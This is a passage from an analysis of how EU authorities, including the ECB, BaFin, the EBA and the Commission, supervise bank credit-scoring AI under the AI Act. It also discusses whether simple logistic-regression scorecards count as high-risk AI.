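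The ECB sees no sufficient legal basis for sending information the other way. Bank supervisors can share confidential findings only where EU law expressly allows it. Article 74 provides for reports to the ECB but not from it, and the ECB is not among the authorities that Article 78 allows to exchange information. If ECB inspectors found the flawed data first, they could not pass their findings to BaFin for an AI Act investigation, and BaFin would have to repeat the work.

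If the ECB finds that a bank's governance breaches banking law, the bank can no longer rely on that governance to be deemed compliant with its quality management duty, and it may be breaching the AI Act as well. BaFin needs the ECB's finding to establish this. It may already have the finding, since its staff work with ECB staff in the joint teams that supervise large banks. But BaFin may not be able to use information it receives as a bank supervisor when it acts as a market surveillance authority.

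In a working document attached to the opinion, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) proposed changing Article 74(7) to say that national authorities "shall" report to the ECB, instead of "should". They would also report to national bank supervisors. The ECB and those supervisors could share confidential information with market surveillance authorities. The ECB also wanted the Act to state that its rules do not affect prudential powers, because deemed compliance might lead banks to think that the ECB applies the AI Act.

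Lawmakers adopted the Digital Omnibus in July 2026 and left Article 74 unchanged, as the European Commission's current published text shows. The same law requires market surveillance authorities and the bodies that protect fundamental rights to exchange information. Equality bodies therefore have an explicit legal route for exchanging information with these authorities, which the ECB had requested for itself but did not get.

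### When two authorities assess linked models

The ECB's other concern would remain even if it could share all its information. EU banking law closely ties internal models, which are not classed as high-risk, to credit-scoring models, which are. Under Article 144 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank can use internal models to calculate its capital requirements only if they play an essential role in approving credit. This discourages banks from keeping one model for their supervisor and another for their actual credit decisions.

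Suppose BaFin finds that postcodes in the scoring model stand in for ethnic origin and orders the bank to remove them. The same postcodes feed the default estimates in the internal model, which the ECB approved. Removing them there could make the estimates less accurate, and a bank needs its prudential supervisor's permission before making a material change to an approved model. Getting permission can take months, while BaFin's deadline is at most 15 working days.

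The bank could remove postcodes from the scoring model and keep them in the capital model. But the more the two models differ, the harder it is to show that the capital model plays an essential role in lending. The conflict will not always arise, because a variable that reflects past discrimination may also predict repayment poorly, in which case both authorities would want it removed.

The ECB expects the two authorities to assess each model at different times, which adds to the difficulty. For example, the ECB might approve an internal model in 2028, and BaFin might object to the linked scoring model in 2030 after a complaint. The ECB acknowledged that better information exchange would not remove the conflict between the requirements. It also proposed excluding simple statistical models from the high-risk category, which would reduce the number of such conflicts. Lawmakers could also have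 given banks more time to correct a scoring model that is tied to an approved internal model.

### Bank supervisors and fundamental rights

The case for financial supervisors is weakest on discrimination, since a credit model can predict defaults accurately and still discriminate unlawfully. The ECB's opinions support this objection. In 2026 it wrote that bank supervisors generally have different mandates and priorities from market surveillance authorities, and that prudential supervisors generally "will not or cannot" pursue breaches of the AI Act.

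*Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes the Act's purpose as including the protection of consumers' fundamental rights. By that standard, a supervisor has to be judged partly on how banks treat the people they reject, which a bank's capital ratio does not measure.

For high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts, Article 74(8) requires member states to choose data protection authorities, or bodies that meet similar conditions, as market surveillance authorities. Lawmakers could have done the same for credit scoring. Recital 158 gives good reasons for avoiding duplicate supervision, but they do not show that a bank supervisor will recognise discrimination.

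The ECB gave a better reply in 2021. It declined the job itself, but argued that national bank supervisors could do it coherently and at reasonable cost because they know how to use investigatory powers against banks. To prove that a credit model discriminates, an authority must get the right files and understand how the model works, and bank supervisors routinely do both. Many of the national authorities also supervise conduct, so they already deal with unfair treatment of customers. A general AI authority such as the Bundesnetzagentur, whose main experience is in regulating networks, would not clearly do better.

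On balance, financial supervisors are a defensible choice if they involve equality bodies early. The Act only partly ensures this. BaFin's duty to involve them under Article 79 begins when it identifies a risk to fundamental rights, and a supervisor that looks only at default rates may never identify one. An equality body can request the file on a model on its own initiative under Article 77, but it first has to know that the model exists. The EU database should help it find out, because banks must register their high-risk credit models there, including those they build for their own use.

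## What the European Banking Authority does and where its powers end

Every member state will have at least one authority deciding what the high-risk rules mean for a bank's credit models, and these authorities may disagree. Preventing such disagreements is a large part of the EBA's job under banking law. It can do much less under the AI Act, because the Act gives it no role.

### What its founding law allows

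No article of the AI Act assigns a task to the EBA. The closest provision is Article 66, under which the AI Board is to cooperate with other EU bodies in fields that include financial services. Member states use the Board to coordinate how they apply the Act. Article 65 lets the Board set up subgroups and invite outside bodies to its meetings, so the EBA can take part if the Board invites it.

The EBA's powers come from Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010. Article 1(2) lists the laws within whose scope the EBA acts, including those on bank capital, payments and consumer credit, and adds any other binding EU act that gives it tasks. The AI Act is not on the list and gives the EBA no tasks. The regulation also uses financial laws to define the "competent authorities" that the EBA coordinates. BaFin is a competent authority in this sense when it reviews a bank's governance, but not when it checks the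 same bank's credit model under the AI Act.

Under Article 1(3), the EBA may also act on matters that the listed laws do not directly cover, such as corporate governance, if this is necessary to apply those laws consistently. Together with its duty to monitor financial innovation, this power is enough to justify surveys, comparisons and advice on AI. It would be weak support for instructing a market surveillance authority on how to classify a credit model.

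| EBA tool | Under banking and payments law | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines (Article 16) | Supervisors and firms must make every effort to comply, and supervisors that do not must give reasons | None on AI Act duties as such, but guidelines on bank governance have an indirect effect |
| Breach-of-law procedure (Article 17) | The EBA can investigate a supervisor that misapplies the law and recommend a remedy | Not available |
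| Mediation (Article 19) | The EBA can help supervisors settle disagreements and, in some cases, impose a decision | Not available |
| Peer review (Article 30) | The EBA compares how supervisors work and recommends improvements | Covers how bank supervisors deal with AI, but not market surveillance |

If BaFin and the French supervisor, the ACPR, disagree about whether a model that a banking group uses in both countries is high-risk, neither can ask the EBA for a binding decision. The Commission could decide through the objection procedure, but only after one supervisor had restricted the model and the other had objected.

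The EBA may be best able to influence compliance with the AI Act indirectly, through its guidelines. Deemed compliance depends on the governance rules in financial services law, and the EBA writes much of the detail of those rules. If it added expectations about AI to its guidelines on internal governance, a bank that ignored them would find it harder to argue that it had met the AI Act's quality management duty. The guidelines would not have this effect for data quality, human oversight or accuracy, because deemed compliance does not cover them.

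### A finished peer review

The EBA recently completed a peer review cycle on a related subject, how national supervisors assess the risk of failures and attacks in banks' information and communication technology (ICT). Supervisors do this in the supervisory review and evaluation process (SREP), their regular examination of each bank. The EBA published the review, with recommendations, in October 2022 and a follow-up on 23 February 2026. The follow-up, which took account of new law, checked whether supervisors had acted on the recommendations, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA publishes follow-up report on ICT risk assessment under the SREP* (2026).

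The EBA (2026) found notable progress but still wanted more work and investment to make ICT supervision consistent across the EU. All but one of the authorities already had a dedicated method for assessing ICT risk (GRC Report, *EBA Sees Stronger ICT Risk Supervision Under DORA but Urges Further Convergence*), and the EBA was merging its separate ICT guidelines into the general ones for the SREP.

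The EBA attributed the progress largely to DORA, the digital resilience law, which began to apply in January 2025. That makes it hard to tell how much the recommendations achieved by themselves. A peer review can show supervisors where they lag behind others, but most of the progress here seems to have come from a binding law.

The process was also slow, with 40 months between the two reports. If the EBA published a review of how bank supervisors examine AI in lending at the end of 2028, after the high-risk duties had applied for a year, a follow-up 40 months later would appear in spring 2032. The EBA could use the review to check whether supervisors look at credit models during the SREP, but not to assess how BaFin handles complaints under the AI Act or whether BaFin's orders to correct a model are strict enough.

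### The mapping exercise of 2025

The EBA's main work on the AI Act so far has been to compare the Act's high-risk requirements with EU banking and payments law. The comparison began in January 2025 and covered only AI for assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, the one high-risk financial use within the EBA's field. On 21 November 2025, the EBA sent the results in a letter to John Berrigan and Roberto Viola, the heads of the Commission's financial services and digital policy departments. It published the letter on 17 December. The letter's annex matches AI Act requirements with existing obligations, including where the Act provides no derogation or other synergy, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA letter outcome of EBA's AI Act mapping exercise* (2025).

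The AI Act gives banks no relief from its human oversight requirements, although banking law covers similar ground. Article 14 requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can understand and override its output and stop the system. Article 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation already requires banks to complement the statistical models behind their capital figures with human judgement and oversight. Under the EBA's 2020 guidelines on loan origination, banks that automate credit decisions should also have override and escalation procedures. A bank can reuse those procedures, but it must still show that they satisfy Article 14. This check only partly duplicates the banking rules, which are mainly meant to prevent bad loans, whereas Article 14 is also meant to protect the applicant.

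The two laws' data requirements are less similar than they sound. The AI Act requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 174 requires the data behind an internal model to represent the bank's actual borrowers. But a bank uses a credit-scoring model on everyone who applies, including the kinds of people it has usually turned away. A dataset of past borrowers could satisfy the banking rule and still contain little information about such applicants.

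On cybersecurity, the AI Act overlaps with DORA, which requires banks to protect all their ICT systems. Article 15 of the AI Act also requires protection against attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting a model's training data. A bank with good security under DORA has already done much of what Article 15 requires on cybersecurity, but the AI Act does not treat compliance with DORA as compliance with Article 15.

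The EBA found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and EU banking and payments law (Bird & Bird, *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*, summarising the accompanying factsheet). It saw no immediate need for new guidelines or changes to existing ones. It cautioned that the exercise was not guidance on how to comply.

The finding on contradictions is believable but modest. It means a bank can obey both sets of rules, although it may have to prove similar things twice. The finding covers the texts of the rules, not how authorities apply them, so authorities could still make conflicting decisions about linked models, as the European Central Bank fears.

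The EBA also had to make its comparison before the technical standards existed. These will spell out what the high-risk requirements mean in practice, and providers that follow the standards are presumed to comply. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. That standard covers quality management, where banks probably need it least because of deemed compliance. Standards on data or human oversight could still create friction with banking law that is not apparent from the articles.

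### The EBA's work in 2026 and 2027

The EBA promised to encourage a common approach among national authorities and give input to the AI Office in 2026 and 2027. It is also an observer on the AI Board Subgroup on Financial Services, where member states discuss how the Act applies in finance. As an observer, it can contribute its knowledge of banking law but has no vote. The subgroup cannot bind national authorities, because the Board only advises and assists.

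The mapping exercise is the most substantial input the EBA has made public. Its later contributions are harder to judge from outside because they consist largely of meetings and advice. As of early December 2026, the EBA does not appear to have issued guidelines or a formal opinion on the high-risk rules. The EBA's *Work programme 2026* (2025) directs its convergence priorities at prudential authorities and at resolution authorities, which deal with failing banks. These priorities fit the EBA's mandate but do not cover the same supervisors' new role in market surveillance.

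EIOPA went further in August 2025 and published an opinion on what supervisors should expect of insurers' AI governance under existing insurance law, including fairness, data management and human oversight. But the opinion does not cover high-risk systems, so it does not settle how supervisors should apply the AI Act to life and health insurance pricing.

### The Commission's guidelines

The AI Act makes the Commission responsible for issuing guidelines. On 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's original deadline, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reported that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The May draft appears to be the latest version as of early December.

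For banks, the most important part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deals with internal models. If a bank uses one AI system both to score loan applicants and to calculate capital, the system is high-risk, even if calculating capital is its main purpose. If the bank uses two systems, only the scoring system is high-risk, even if one feeds its results into the other. To decide whether a bank has one system or two, supervisors would have to look at the software, its functions and its links to other systems in each case, which gives them plenty of room to disagree.

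The draft also affects which older models are exempt. It refers to the rules on "material changes" to internal models for judging whether a bank has significantly changed a credit model's design. The EBA drafted the technical standards containing those rules, so its work on bank capital could help determine when an old scoring model loses its exemption. The standards don't fully suit this purpose because they are based partly on how much a change lowers a bank's capital requirements. A change could lead to many more refusals for one group of applicants while barely affecting capital.

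Prudential approval may also affect whether the exemption applies. Under the draft, a bank that tests changes to an approved internal model outside live operations does not put the changed system into service until the changes are approved. If a bank uses such a system for scoring and is still waiting for approval on 2 December 2027, the changed version might therefore not count as an existing system.

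Other passages set boundaries that supervisors will have to enforce. A system that sets the price of a loan falls into the credit-scoring category only if it also assesses creditworthiness. Travel loans and premium credit cards do not count as essential services, so a system solely for those products is not high-risk, but its provider must be able to demonstrate this to the market surveillance authority. Few banks that use the same model for ordinary consumer loans are likely to gain much from this exclusion. In insurance, the draft extends the category to private long-term care insurance and personal pensions but excludes claims handling.

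General-purpose assistants could also be classified as high-risk. The European Commission proposed this classification for any system whose provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An AI lab could then be the provider of a high-risk system because its general assistant can assess loan applicants, even if the lab never advertised that use. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for large banks, objected in its *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-risk AI* (2026). It wanted the classification to require positive evidence that the provider promotes or facilitates a high-risk use.

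The Commission must also issue guidelines under Article 96(1)(e) on how the AI Act relates to other EU law, including how to keep enforcement consistent. Those guidelines would be the natural place to build on the EBA's annex and explain what a bank can reuse. The Commission does not appear to have published any such guidelines for financial services. The May draft's pages on internal models cover a small part of the subject, and only for classification. In March 2026, the ECB asked the Commission to coordinate its AI Act guidance more closely with the EU's financial supervisors.

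### Is a simple scorecard high-risk AI?

Many credit scorecards use logistic regression, a statistical method much older than today's AI. It gives each fact about an applicant a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default. Suppose a small scorecard starts at −3 and adds 0.8 for every payment the applicant missed last year. The total is the logarithm of the odds of default. An applicant with no missed payments has a default probability of about 5%, and one with two has about 20%. A person chooses which facts to include, but the computer estimates the weights from past loans.

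The ECB wants lawmakers or the Commission to exclude such models from the high-risk category when banks use them for credit scoring. It argues mainly that they are transparent, because a small and stable set of weights fully explains every score. In its view, the high-risk rules are aimed at complex "black-box" systems. It also argues that banks have long used these models under close supervision, so new duties would raise costs without reducing risk much. The ECB's guide to internal models already exempts them from its stricter expectations for complex models. The ECB would not automatically exclude a regression that forms part of a more complex AI system.

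The ECB supported its position by citing the European Parliament's resolution of 25 November 2025 on AI in finance. Bird & Bird described the resolution as favouring proportionate implementation without unnecessary burdens. The resolution carries political weight but does not change the law, and the July 2026 amendments did not settle the question.

AFME instead argued in July 2026 that a static logistic regression is not AI. Its reasons were that such a model always produces the same output from the same input, does not adapt, uses variables chosen by people and stays under human control. If the Commission disagreed, AFME wanted it at least to treat these models as not high-risk.

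Some of these points are weak under the Act's definition. An AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so it does not have to, and many neural networks also give the same answer every time they receive the same input. The main test is whether a system infers from its input how to produce an output. A scorecard with weights estimated from past loans arguably does that, unlike one whose weights were set by an expert.

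AFME has better support in the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI. Paragraph 42 excludes some systems that use linear or logistic regression, on the grounds that they do not go beyond basic data processing. But the passage is about speeding up or approximating mathematical optimisation, which is a different task from predicting whether a person will repay a loan. The ECB said the Commission could clarify this paragraph.

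The May 2026 draft offers little help to either of them. It leaves the definition of AI to the 2025 guidelines and describes a system's intended purpose as "the only relevant determinant" of whether it falls within Annex III. Under that approach, a scorecard that counts as AI is high-risk however simple it is. The draft's examples of systems outside the credit-scoring category include those that value collateral, but not simple scoring models.

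There is also a good argument in principle against an exclusion, because the reasons for treating credit scoring as high-risk do not depend on the method. A bank can refuse people credit with a simple model as easily as with a complex one, and logistic regression can also reproduce past discrimination. Transparency makes discrimination easier to find, but only if someone looks for it, and the high-risk rules require the bank to examine its data for bias. A transparent model should also be cheaper to document and explain, which weakens the complaint about costs.

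Applicants would still have some protection under an exclusion. Data protection law applies to scoring whatever the method, and the new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for an explanation and human review when a lender assesses them automatically. But neither requires the AI Act's conformity assessment or registration in the EU database, so authorities would find it harder to detect a biased scorecard before anyone complained. There is a reasonable case for lighter duties on simple models, but not a strong one for exempting them altogether, given how many lending decisions they influence.

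National authorities can disagree about whether a scorecard is AI. If BaFin decided that one was and Spain's central bank decided that it was not, a banking group using it in both countries would need a conformity assessment for its German business but not for its Spanish business. AFME warned of such differences. The EBA could raise the problem in the subgroup or advise the Commission, but it could not make either authority change its decision. The Commission's final guidelines will not be binding either, so a lasting answer would have to come from the EU's Court of Justice or from lawmakers.
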